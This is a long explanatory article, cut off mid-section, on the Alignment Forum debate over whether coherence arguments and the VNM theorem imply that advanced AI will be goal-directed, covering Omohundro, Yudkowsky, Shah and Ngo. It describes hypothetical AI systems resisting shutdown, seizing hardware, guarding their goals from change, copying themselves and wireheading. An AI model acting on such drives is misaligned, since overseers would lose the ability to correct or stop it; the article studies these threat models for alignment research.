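# Does coherence imply goal-directedness? The Alignment Forum debate of 2018–2021

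## What coherence arguments say and what was inferred from them before 2018

A coherence argument is an argument that an agent whose choices violate certain consistency rules will lose something by its own standards. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Economists, statisticians and philosophers developed the classic coherence arguments during the twentieth century, mostly to explain why a rational person should choose among uncertain prospects by maximizing expected utility. From about 2008, a few writers on the dangers of advanced AI used the same arguments in the hope of predicting how a machine far more capable than any human would behave, before anyone had built one.

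The attempt led to a long dispute on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on how to make AI systems do what people intend. In December 2018, Rohin Shah argued in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments alone do not show that an intelligent system will pursue goals. This mattered because the usual case for expecting advanced AI to be dangerous concerns systems that pursue goals even when humans stand in the way. Over the next three years, other researchers replied, some defending the older reasoning and others trying to repair it. They disagreed about a small body of mathematics and a few texts in which Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky applied it to AI.

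### Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

The theory starts from preferences. An agent prefers one thing to another if it would choose the first when it could have either. It chooses among outcomes, meaning ways things could turn out, and among lotteries over outcomes. A lottery in this sense is any list of outcomes with a probability for each, so "an apple with probability 0.5, otherwise a cherry" is a lottery, and so is a certain apple. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher meaning more preferred. To find the expected utility of a lottery, one multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

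EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

An expected-utility maximizer is an agent that always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, for some utility function. Suppose such an agent assigns utility 10 to an apple, 6 to a banana and 0 to a cherry. An even chance of an apple or a cherry has expected utility 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the agent prefers a guaranteed banana. If the chance of the apple rises to 70 per cent, the lottery's expected utility is 7 and the agent prefers it to the banana.

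Why should anyone choose like that? In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave an answer that starts from four axioms about preferences:

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one to the other or is exactly indifferent between them. It never simply lacks a view.
- *Transitivity*: an agent that likes lottery L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, likes L at least as much as N.
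- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, then some gamble between L and N is exactly as good, for the agent, as M.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers L to M, it still does so after someone mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with a third lottery.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) theorem shows that any preferences obeying all four axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility. That is, some utility function exists such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility.

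In the proof, the best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. By continuity, each outcome in between is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and its utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. The agent above is indifferent between a banana and a 60 per cent chance of an apple (otherwise a cherry), so the banana's utility is 0.6, or 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. By independence, replacing every outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble doesn't change how much the agent likes the lottery. Each lottery therefore reduces to an overall chance of getting the best outcome instead of the worst, and that chance is its expected utility.

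The theorem concerns the form of an agent's preferences, not their content, so an agent that assigns 10 to cherries and 0 to apples satisfies the axioms just as well. The agent does not need to store a utility function or calculate with one; it only has to choose as if it did. A thousand outcomes allow infinitely many lotteries, but a thousand utilities are enough to summarize how the agent would choose among all of them.

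### Losing by one's own lights

Coherence arguments are meant to explain why an agent should obey the axioms. The best known is the money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one, ending up with what it started with minus some money.

An agent violates transitivity if it prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. Suppose such an agent will pay a penny each time to get the fruit it prefers, and it starts with an apple and a dollar. A trader offers it a cherry for the apple and one cent, then a banana for the cherry and one cent, and finally an apple for the banana and one cent. The agent accepts each trade and ends up with an apple and 97 cents. The trader can then start again.

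No utility function fits these preferences, because the apple's number would have to be higher than the banana's, the banana's higher than the cherry's, and the cherry's higher than the apple's. The agent has also followed a dominated strategy, which means that another available strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Refusing all three trades would have left it with the apple and the whole dollar.

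Calling this a loss means assuming that the agent wants pennies, and that it cares which fruit it holds but not how it got it. An agent that liked swapping fruit for its own sake would have gained something for its three cents. These assumptions are uncontroversial when the agent is a shopper, but they became one of the main points of contention when the agent was a hypothetical machine whose wants were unknown.

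Similar arguments apply to probabilities. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and a 60 per cent chance of no rain. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the agent spends $1.20 to get $1.00. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book.

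The VNM theorem takes probabilities as given, as in a casino, but other theorems do not. Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences. The complete class theorem, from statistics, says roughly that a decision rule which no other rule dominates must maximize expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. Yudkowsky relied on theorems like these as well as on the VNM theorem. Completeness is harder to defend with sure-loss arguments than transitivity is, and writers on the Forum later disputed whether an agent that merely lacks some preferences must ever suffer a sure loss.

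### Omohundro's drives

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro brought this material into the discussion of AI risk. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that advanced AI systems "of any design" would show certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. He began by arguing that a system that can improve its own algorithms will do better at its task from then on, so it has a strong reason to study itself and make such changes. A careless change could also alter its goals, so it has reason to protect them by making them explicit as a utility function.

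*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a short talk Omohundro gave on the paper in Memphis in March 2008, uses the example of a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives round and round without ever being better off. Omohundro counted an agent as exploited if it loses resources with no compensating benefit according to its own values. He read the expected utility theorem as showing that any agent that does not behave as if it maximized expected utility is open to exploitation.

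He also proposed a mechanism that would push real agents towards the ideal. Competitors in a market look for irrational behaviour and take money from whoever displays it, and natural selection does something similar to animals. But both processes only correct weaknesses that some rival is already exploiting. A machine examining its own design could consider every possible weakness and remove it before any rival exploited it, if doing so did not take too many resources.

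Omohundro then drew alarming conclusions, which he illustrated with a chess-playing robot. The robot will resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. It will try to get more hardware, by theft if necessary, because more hardware would help it play. It will also protect its utility function from tampering, because it would play less chess if it came to value something else.

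All of these conclusions assume that the robot wants to win at chess. Omohundro stated this assumption openly, defining an intelligent system as one "attempting to accomplish some goal by taking actions in the world", whatever the goal and whatever the architecture. The scope of his claim is therefore ambiguous, because he said it covered neural networks, theorem provers and everything else his audience was building, but his definition included only systems that pursue goals. The coherence argument in his paper only turns goals that an agent already has into a single consistent utility function.

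Critics noticed weak points in that narrower use well before Shah wrote. *AI prediction case study 5* argued that the VNM theorem does not directly imply that anything will drive an AI to become an expected-utility maximizer. At most, it implies that an agent that falls short will lose assets in certain circumstances. Omohundro himself had conceded that real agents can only be approximately rational.

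### Yudkowsky's case for coherence

Most later participants met the argument in the form that Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it. He is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *The AI Alignment Problem*, a lecture at Stanford on 5 May 2016, Yudkowsky (2016) began with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and objected that they are not a utility function. He used three examples of what he called being visibly stupid to explain why we would want one.

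The first example is the money pump again, with a passenger who pays for car rides from Berkeley to San Francisco to San Jose and back to Berkeley. In the next, a hospital administrator has $1.2 million to divide among equipment, supplies and a liver transplant for a sick child. If the hospital spends $1 million to save one life while turning down equipment that would save a life for $100,000, it could save ten people instead of one by moving the money. Once no such improvement remains, the hospital is behaving as if it had put a single dollar price on a life, buying everything that saves a life for less and nothing that costs more. This conclusion doesn't require anyone at the hospital to value money for its own sake, but it does require the hospital to be trying to save lives, which the example assumes.

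The remaining example is the Allais paradox, which concerns the independence axiom. Yudkowsky asked his audience to choose between a certain $1 million and a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. Most people take the certain million, which is consistent with a utility function if they value the first million more than nine times as much as the next four. He then offered a choice between a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and a 45 per cent chance of $5 million, and most people choose the chance of $5 million. No utility function is consistent with both choices. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first choice requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m), while the second requires 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m), which simplifies to u($1m) < 0.9 × u($5m).

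To show how the inconsistency loses money, Yudkowsky described the second pair of gambles as a coin flip followed by the first pair. A switch, initially set to the certain $1 million, determines which gamble the player will face if the coin comes up heads. Before the flip, the player pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin comes up heads, the player faces the original choice, prefers the certain million, and pays another penny to move the switch back. If it comes up tails, the player wins nothing and has lost a penny. Either way, the player would have done better by leaving the switch alone.

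From these cases Yudkowsky concluded that sufficiently advanced agents "will behave as if they have coherent probability distributions and consistent utility functions". He had qualified this earlier in the transcript, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, by describing his subject as machines that make very good decisions "in the service of whatever goals they may have been programmed with".

Yudkowsky then gives an example of a dangerous utility function. A robot's utility is 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The robot never stops pouring, because more water always makes it slightly more probable that the cauldron is full, and it builds more robots in case someone suspends it. Later in the lecture, he argues that acquiring resources and computing power and avoiding shutdown would help a machine whether its goal is to make paperclips or diamonds, just as a traveller to either Toronto or Tokyo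 starts with a ride to the airport. Researchers call these aims convergent instrumental subgoals because they help with most final goals. He also claims that any degree of intelligence can serve any goal, but he limits this claim to utility functions that are compact and that a machine can evaluate over the world. The part of the lecture on coherence has no such restriction, and he does not argue there that an agent that avoids circular car rides will have a utility function like the cauldron robot's.

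He set out the step from intelligence to coherence most carefully in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment. He argued that violations of coherence go together with plainly wasteful behaviour, such as spending $150 on three taxi rides to end up where one started. Strong and general optimization, in his account, removes wasteful behaviour when a better alternative is easy to find. He also argued that if humans can predict a particular inconsistency, a more capable agent can find and fix it, so humans should not expect to be able to name in advance any significant inconsistency in such an agent.

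This is a claim about how the agent will look to us. No physical agent can be perfectly coherent. Yudkowsky gave the example of an agent that assigns a theorem a low probability and then, after thinking about a useful lemma, assigns a higher probability to the theorem and the lemma together. He listed several ways his conclusion could fail. An inconsistency that did the agent no harm might survive, and so might one in a system that its makers had scaled up by brute force and then prevented from modifying itself. Some better alternative to probability theory might exist. On a companion page he gave a 75 per cent probability that an agent powerful enough to matter for human survival would have undergone strong, general optimization, and he advised against making coherence "a load bearing premise" of any plan for safe development.

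The Arbital article is mixed on whether the argument presupposes goals. The taxi passenger is worse off only on the assumption of "a coherent preference for money or something that can be bought with money". But Yudkowsky wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a training process strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, would remove the waste, as would selection for fitness or an agent that seeks goals and dislikes waste. With reinforcement learning or selection, the standard for waste comes from outside the agent, so the argument can start without assuming that the agent wants anything, but it then needs a premise about what the outside process rewards.

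Yudkowsky's longer essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, published on Arbital and then in 2019 on the discussion site LessWrong, covers the same material for general readers and includes the hospital example again. In the essay, behaviour counts as foolish when the agent gives up things it wants and gets nothing it wants in return. Yudkowsky inferred an agent's preferences from what it will give up to get from one situation to another, which makes sense only if there are resources the agent would rather keep than waste.

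### The inference under dispute

Many readers took from these texts a chain of reasoning that goes roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligent agent will have no exploitable inconsistencies that humans can see, since it could see them too and would remove them.
2. Its choices will therefore look coherent to us.
3. An agent with coherent choices behaves like an expected-utility maximizer, for some utility function.
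4. We should therefore expect a superintelligent agent to look like an expected-utility maximizer.
5. Expected-utility maximizers are dangerous, because with almost any utility function they do better by acquiring resources, avoiding shutdown and protecting their aims from change.
6. We should therefore expect a superintelligent agent to be dangerous unless its makers take special care.

Yudkowsky predicts that a superintelligent agent will look coherent, with some exceptions that he lists. If one grants the axioms, it follows mathematically that a coherent agent can be described as maximizing expected utility. The claim that such an agent would be dangerous rests on examples. In all of them, the utility function depends on some state of the world, such as games won or a full cauldron, that an agent with more resources is better able to bring about. The VNM theorem does not limit utility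 functions to this kind. Shah objected that without a limit, any behaviour maximizes some utility function, so looking like a maximizer is no evidence that an agent pursues goals.

Omohundro and Yudkowsky may never have asserted the whole chain of inference. Both wrote about agents that already had goals, and their defenders later said they had meant only that an agent pursuing goals well will maximize expected utility. Shah replied that readers came away with the stronger claim whether or not anyone had intended it. That is easy to believe of Yudkowsky's lecture, which moves within minutes from an example about circular car rides to one about an unstoppable broomstick.

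Later reconstructions differ on the same point. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, began hers with "Whatever things you care about", which makes caring about something a premise. The philosopher Adam Bales, who named Omohundro and Yudkowsky as his inspiration, stated the argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* as a prediction that any artificial general intelligence will behave as if maximizing expected utility.

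### The main posts, December 2018 to November 2021

Most of the posts below stand together on the Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page.

- December 2018: Shah, *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (he later changed "imply" to "entail"), opens the debate.
- January 2019: Shah, *Will humans build goal-directed agents?*, considers other reasons to expect goal pursuit, such as economic pressure.
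- February 2019: Richard Ngo, *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, questions what coherence means outside the theorems.
- March 2019: Wei Dai, *Three ways that "Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent" can be false*, replies to the Arbital article.
- May 2019: Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* appears on LessWrong.
- December 2019: Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's logic but sees a connection that it misses.
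- January 2021: Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman, *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness*, compare proposed definitions.
- 25 March 2021: Grace argues that coherence still pushes agents towards goal-directed behaviour.
- 8 April 2021: AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, from Grace's research group, summarizes the arguments.
- August 2021: Alex Turner, *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives*, counts preference orderings.
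- November 2021: Ngo and Yudkowsky, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty*, debate whether capable planning brings dangerous goal pursuit with it.

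## The twitching robot: Shah's argument that any behaviour maximizes some utility function

Shah published his post as part of *Value Learning*, an Alignment Forum sequence about one approach to making AI safe. The ambitious version of this approach is to give an AI a utility function that captures what people actually value. After several posts on how hard this is, the sequence turns to why anyone should expect a powerful AI to have a utility function at all. Coherence arguments were a standard reason to expect one.

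Shah distinguished two arguments that advanced AI will be goal-directed. One infers this from the system's intelligence alone, and the other holds that humans are likely to build goal-directed systems. His post attacks only the first, and he discussed the second in his next post. He did not formally define "goal-directed" and said he was relying on "fuzzy intuitions". Grace later described goal-directedness as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely", which fits most uses in the debate.

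In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez reduced Shah's argument to two premises and a conclusion. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so the fact that a system's behaviour maximizes some utility function doesn't imply that the behaviour is goal-directed. Nobody in the exchange seriously disputed the logic. Shah supported the first premise with a formula and the second with three examples of odd agents.

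### A utility function made to order

Suppose we know an agent's entire policy, that is, the action it would take after every possible universe-history. A universe-history is everything that has happened so far, in order, including what the agent itself did. Shah asked whether we could tell from the policy if the agent is an expected-utility maximizer. His answer was that it always is, because we can write down this utility function:

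U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The utility function assigns 1 to each action the agent's policy prescribes and 0 to every other action, so following the policy maximizes utility.

A small case makes this concrete. An agent acts twice, and each time it can go left or right. Its policy is to go left at the start, then right if it has gone left, and left if it has gone right. The formula gives the four possible courses these utilities:

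| Course taken | Step one | Step two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Left, then left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, then left | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, then right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent's actual course scores highest. If we instead fill in the formula with the policy of always going right, "right, then right" scores 2 and "left, then right" drops to 1. There are eight possible policies, since the agent has two options at the start, two after a left and two after a right. Each is optimal for the utility function we build from it.

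Shah wrote that any other policy earns less than the actual one. This is slightly wrong, though the argument doesn't depend on it. A policy that also goes left and then right, but would have acted differently after going right first, earns 2 as well, because the two policies differ only in a situation that never comes up.

The formula can't help anyone predict the agent, because we have to know what the agent does after every history before we can write the function down. One commenter recalled calling it the Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function, after the marksman who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. The commenter meant that the concept was useless, and Shah's argument depends on this. If a function like this exists for every possible agent, then learning that a future AI will maximize some utility function rules out no behaviour.

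Shah said that others had given the formula before and linked to the bottom of page 6 of a paper he did not name. That paper is probably *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda published the month before his post.

### When obeying ends the episode

In the comments, a co-author of the paper Shah had linked to called Shah's thesis correct and highly valuable, but noted that the short formula can fail when some actions end the episode. In reinforcement learning, an episode is one run of the agent from start to finish.

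Suppose instead that going left at the start ends the episode, while going right leads to further steps. The policy still prescribes left at the start, and it prescribes an action at each later step. An agent that goes left earns 1 and stops. An agent that goes right earns 0 for that step, but it can then follow the policy and earn 1 at every later step. With one later step its total is 1, which ties with going left. With three its total is 3, so a maximizer of this utility function would go right, and the policy does not maximize it.

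The co-author's fix is to keep utility at 0 from the first deviation onwards. Going right then earns 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 0, while obeying earns 1. According to the co-author, the paper's version gives the agent a reward of 1 if and only if its history belongs to a set H. To fit a given policy, H would contain only the histories that the policy could have produced. Shah accepted the point and said he had probably been assuming an agent that runs forever, for which both versions work.

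A later proof, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), uses penalties to avoid this problem. It works with Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves from state to state by choosing actions. The reward is 0 for any action the policy might take in the current state and −1 for any other action. In the example, going left earns 0. Going right earns −1 at once, and nothing the agent does afterwards can bring the total back up, because no reward is above 0. Ending early therefore loses the agent no reward, and the formula needs no special rule about deviations.

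The proof also covers policies that involve chance, which Shah's formula does not obviously do. Under this reward, any policy that takes only actions the original policy sometimes takes is optimal. If an agent picks at random among all the actions open to it, the reward is therefore 0 everywhere and every policy is optimal. Such an agent maximizes expected reward only because its reward function gives the same reward to everything it could do.

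### What is left of the VNM theorem

Shah noted that the VNM theorem seems to have no content if every agent already counts as an expected-utility maximizer. He answered that the theorem is mostly about lotteries, which his set-up excluded by assuming that the policy leads deterministically to one universe-history. The axioms of continuity and independence concern lotteries, so they constrain nothing in a deterministic world. The remaining requirement is that the agent's preferences put the outcomes in a transitive order. If we observe only that the agent ended up with one history when it could have had others, we can always meet this requirement by ranking that history first and leaving the others tied below it.

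The theorem is more useful to an agent that is uncertain about the world and already has a complete and consistent ordering of outcomes, because it gives that agent a rule for choosing under uncertainty. Shah thought it could also be more informative if outcomes were world states, meaning snapshots of the world at one time. But he saw no reason to assume that an AI would care only about snapshots, and whether one may restrict the theorem in this way became a separate dispute.

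In a later comment he described the theorem as a way to write down choices compactly. With 1,000 possible outcomes, listing an agent's choice between every pair takes 499,500 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the 1,000 outcomes records the same information. If the agent can also choose between lotteries, the list of pairs becomes infinite, and a ranking is no longer enough because it doesn't show whether the agent would take a sure second-best over an even chance of the best. If the choices satisfy the VNM axioms, one number per outcome is enough to determine all of them. The theorem doesn't restrict what those numbers are. People often get stronger conclusions by adding conditions, such as that utility rises with money, but those conclusions come from the added conditions and not from the theorem.

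Shah thought this should make it feel strange to derive catastrophe from the theorem alone. He considered a deterministic universe that an AI can predict perfectly. If AI is dangerous in our world, it should be dangerous in that one too. But there the theorem implies only that an AI which picks A over B and B over C will also pick A over C, and few people would try to derive human extinction from that. The danger depends on how the AI ranks particular outcomes, which the axioms don't specify.

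One critic objected that Shah's construction works less well when we know a system's full counterfactual behaviour, meaning what it would do in every situation we might put it in. We can often learn this about computer programs by running them repeatedly. Shah agreed that expected-utility maximization is not vacuous in that case, and that coherence arguments might then imply goal-directed behaviour in some sense. But he still held a narrower version of his conclusion, that coherence arguments do not imply AI risk without further assumptions about the structure of the world or the space of utility functions.

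The Allais paradox illustrates both sides of this exchange. People usually prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. If the only outcomes are sums of money, no utility function fits both choices, so knowing how someone would choose in both situations can show that they are incoherent. But both choices can maximize expected utility if "nothing, after passing up a certain million" counts as a different outcome from plain "nothing". For example, let $1 million have utility 1, $5 million 1.2, plain nothing 0, and nothing after passing up a certain million −1. The certain million is then worth 1, against 0.9 × 1.2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.98 for the 90 per cent chance of $5 million. The 45 per cent chance of $5 million is worth 0.45 × 1.2 = 0.54, against 0.5 for the 50 per cent chance of $1 million.

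### How finely to divide the options

Philosophers had already discussed this problem. Shah later read philosopher James Dreier's *Rational preference: Decision theory as a theory of practical rationality* and said that it contained basically all the technical content of his post in greater depth.

Dreier thought it misleading to treat decision theory as advice to maximize expected utility. If your preferences break the axioms, no utility function represents them, so you have none to maximize. If they obey the axioms, you are already maximizing expected utility. He thought the only useful advice was to pay attention to the axioms.

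But the axioms themselves risk becoming trivial if we may divide options as finely as we like, a practice Dreier called fine individuation. Suppose someone takes a pear over a plum on Monday, a plum over a fig on Tuesday, and a fig over a pear on Wednesday. These choices look intransitive, but Monday's pear and Wednesday's pear are different options, if only because they come at different times. The person may like pears at the start of the week. Dreier concluded that nobody could reveal intransitive preferences through behaviour, because no two occasions offer exactly the same things. Shah recognized this as essentially his own move from world states to universe-histories.

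Dreier suggested asking the person whether the day of the week mattered to them. If they say it didn't, then pears on different days count as the same option, and their choices were inconsistent. Shah took this as a partial admission that behaviour alone cannot reveal inconsistency, although he warned that this summary was not quite accurate. Asking also works better for humans than for the machines in the AI debate, because the argument Shah was attacking is supposed to apply to systems that nobody has built yet and whose wants nobody knows.

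### Three agents that want nothing

The formula shows that some utility function fits any behaviour. Shah still needed examples of behaviour that isn't goal-directed, and he offered three agents:

- a robot that constantly twitches;
- an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter "A";
- an agent that follows a policy someone has generated at random, with a random action for every history.

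All three maximize the utility function that the formula constructs for them. Shah also claimed that nobody can exploit them. A money pump works only on an agent that trades, and the twitching robot neither accepts nor refuses trades. Shah doubted that it makes sense to speak of the robot's preferences, at least in the ordinary sense. Taking its battery would not leave it worse off by its own standards, because it has no preference about keeping the battery.

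Shah considered two ways of giving such agents preferences anyway. Under the first, an agent prefers one history to another if it would choose it after plenty of time to think. But we could say the same of a thermostat or a rock, and to reply that rocks don't choose, we need an account of choosing that includes AIs and excludes thermostats. The second is to infer preferences from behaviour, which leads back to the formula and its empty utility functions.

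A reviewer of the post thought this gave too little credit to coherence arguments, which the reviewer took to include the idea that you can't be willing to give away unlimited money for nothing. That idea does suggest some goal pursuit. Shah replied that no theorem forbids giving the money away. He might give someone all his money because he thinks they share his goals and would spend it better, or because he wants them to be happy. The gift is a mistake only under a further assumption about what he values. He suggested that "coherence theorems" might be a clearer name for what he was criticizing.

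Another objection was that a twitching robot might not be harmless. It can't twitch if it breaks down, so a very capable robot might seize resources to protect itself. Shah agreed that a superintelligent agent trying to maximize the amount of twitching would be a threat, but his robot isn't trying to do that. He adopted another reader's suggestion to picture it as a random number generator wired to motor controls. If such a robot breaks down, we can say after the fact that its utility function assigned 1 to breaking at exactly that moment.

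Another commenter proposed a utility function for the constant twitcher that doesn't depend on hindsight. A twitch at step t has utility (1/3)^t, with steps numbered from 0. Each twitch is therefore worth more than all later twitches combined, because 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + ... adds up to only half the value of the present one. A robot with this utility function would never skip a twitch to repair its power supply, whereas one that valued every twitch equally would skip one to secure a thousand. Until a chance to make repairs arises, the two robots behave identically, and both are expected-utility maximizers. Whether the robot is dangerous depends on which utility function it has, which the coherence theorems don't determine.

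The objector then asked what would happen if someone cut the wire between the robot's controller and its motor, since a robot with that utility function might work to get the wire repaired. The commenter replied that in the usual formal models an agent can always take any of its available actions, and that "having a utility function" means nothing outside some such model. If a model did allow blocked actions, one could write a utility function for "twitch if you can, and otherwise take the first action in alphabetical order". This reply keeps the mathematical claim intact, but it also shows how far the construction is from real machines, whose wires can break.

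### Whether such an agent could be intelligent

Shah argued that a twitching robot could be intelligent, in response to the objection that its stupidity makes it irrelevant to worries about superintelligent systems. The robot could contain a system that predicts the future very accurately and knows how to bring about many different outcomes, but has no influence on what the robot does. Shah thought that anyone who found this system by inspecting the robot's workings would reasonably call the robot intelligent.

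The reply depends on what "intelligent" means. Omohundro had defined an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish goals, and by that definition the clever twitching robot doesn't qualify. Shah anticipated this. If intelligence includes having goals by definition, he said, he would instead claim that we may not want to build superintelligent AI, because we could build other things that are equally useful without the same risks.

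Shah "wholeheartedly" agreed with the objection that no one would ever build a superintelligent twitching robot. But he noted that this is a claim about people, or about whatever process produces the agent, so anyone who relies on it is arguing from facts about the world rather than from coherence. He thought such arguments could succeed, but wanted people to make them openly so that others could check the facts.

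### Where the usual dangers get their goals

If any behaviour maximizes some utility function, the argument that expected-utility maximizers are dangerous would imply that every behaviour is dangerous, including a rock's. Shah therefore thought the familiar arguments for danger must rely on something more than utility maximization, and he examined three of them to find it.

Omohundro's argument for convergent instrumental subgoals assumes that the system has goals, as his definition of AI shows. Shah objected that having a utility function doesn't imply having goals. The coherence theorems give a utility function, but it may be a degenerate one like the twitching robot's, and Omohundro's paper doesn't show that a system with such a function will gather resources or resist being switched off.

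Another argument appeals to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. On this argument, an AI maximizing a utility function that is even slightly wrong could bring about a catastrophe. Shah considered utility functions that assign 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest. Suppose the designers mistakenly assign 1 instead of 0 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. The utility function is slightly wrong, but the error can cause nothing worse than a stubbed toe.

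The worry is much more serious when the mistake concerns a high-level concept, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality. A machine that had this wrong might give everyone pleasant illusions. But utility functions built from such concepts are a very special subset of all possible ones, and Shah thought they would all lead to goal-directed behaviour. He preferred to restate the worry as "if you have a slightly incorrect goal, you can get catastrophic outcomes". This version still holds, but it assumes that the machine has a goal.

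The remaining argument concerns wireheading, in which a system takes control of its reward signal and sets it to the maximum. A well-known version features AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns to maximize the reward it receives through an external channel. In such arguments, the agent considers changing how it evaluates its actions and judges the change by the new standard, so it would approve of a change that made everything score 100. Shah cited Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value*, which argues that the problem disappears if the agent judges the change by its old standard.

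Shah saw wireheading as a problem with explicit reward maximization, where a system adds up its rewards from every time step regardless of how it got them. Most agents that can be described as maximizing a utility function, including the twitching robot, have no reward signal and add nothing up. He didn't think AI systems had to be built as reward maximizers, but he admitted that he didn't know how to build systems that reliably avoid these problems.

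### What Shah did not claim

Shah ends the post by suggesting that researchers could try to build systems that we can model as expected-utility maximizers but that are neither goal-directed nor explicit reward maximizers. He does not offer a design or say that AI will turn out this way by default.

He also did not claim that utility functions are always uninformative. If an agent contains an explicitly written utility function and maximizes its expected value, he expected goal-driven behaviour most of the time. A function that someone has written down has to be fairly simple, and he thought simple functions were especially likely to produce such behaviour. The twitching robot's function, by contrast, exists only in an observer's description of the robot.

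About a year after publishing the post, Shah wrote that it does not show that arguments for AI risk are wrong, only that they rest on intuitions rather than provable theorems. He thought it likely that people would build goal-directed agents. In his view, the VNM theorem describes how a goal-directed agent should think but does not support the prediction that AI systems will be such agents. Many critics had told him he was missing the point of arguments about expected utility, and he replied that he was doing so deliberately. He agreed with a reviewer that the post limits the types of valid arguments for worrying about goal-directedness.

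Shah was somewhat worried that people who read the post in isolation would get the wrong impression, since he had written it as part of a sequence. For example, he sometimes heard the objection that there will be economic pressure towards goal-directed AI, but his argument was compatible with this and he had discussed it in the next post.

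## The trader who goes in circles: whether outcomes are world states or whole histories

Shah's formula works only if utility may depend on the agent's whole history, including its own actions. The money pump works only if it may not. The fruit trader who pays three cents to get back to its original apple shows the difference. If an outcome is simply the fruit it holds, its utility function would have to satisfy

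U(apple) > U(banana) > U(cherry) > U(apple)

which is impossible.

If an outcome is a whole history, the contradiction disappears. Going round once and ending with the apple and 97 cents now differs from keeping the apple and the dollar throughout, and the trader may prefer it. Suppose the trader likes variety. It values a cherry after the first offer, a banana after the second and an apple after the third at ten cents each, and any other fruit at those moments at nothing. Accepting all three trades is then worth 30 − 3 = 27 cents. Refusing them all is worth 10 cents, for the apple it still has after the third offer, so by its own standards the trader does better to trade.

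A commenter on Shah's post objected by writing down a similar function for a trader that circles forever. If utility can depend on histories, the commenter said, then none of the standard examples of circular preferences still work, so Yudkowsky can't have meant histories. Shah fully agreed with the first part and accepted that he was arguing against something nobody had intended. But he complained that people presented the intended argument as a consequence of a theorem, when it rests on an intuition about what AI systems will care about.

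Paying to go in a circle isn't unusual. Grace, writing for AI Impacts, imagined an airline boasting that it had money-pumped a passenger, who isn't worried. A writer on LessWrong described someone who eats a very good meal and would happily pay to be hungry again to enjoy another.

### Ngo's two definitions

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo tried to define "coherent" precisely for an agent that acts over time. He first pointed out that the VNM theorem concerns an agent's preferences at a single moment, whereas Yudkowsky's prediction concerns behaviour that we observe over time. The preferences in the theorem are hypothetical, because the outcomes exclude one another and nobody can watch the agent receive one and then choose again from the same list. Yudkowsky's prediction therefore needs a new definition of coherence,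 and Ngo considered two.

In the state definition, outcomes are world states. An agent's behaviour is coherent if its choices fit some consistent set of preferences over lotteries between states, and if the utilities also satisfy the Bellman equation, a standard formula in reinforcement learning:

V(s) = r(s) + the expected V of what follows if the agent acts as well as it can from s

Here r(s) is a fixed value for being in state s, and V(s) is r(s) plus the value the agent can expect afterwards. A coherent agent always takes the action with the highest expected V.

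Under the history definition, an outcome is a course of the universe from beginning to end, which Ngo called a world-trajectory. The agent's preferences about the future may then depend on the past in any way.

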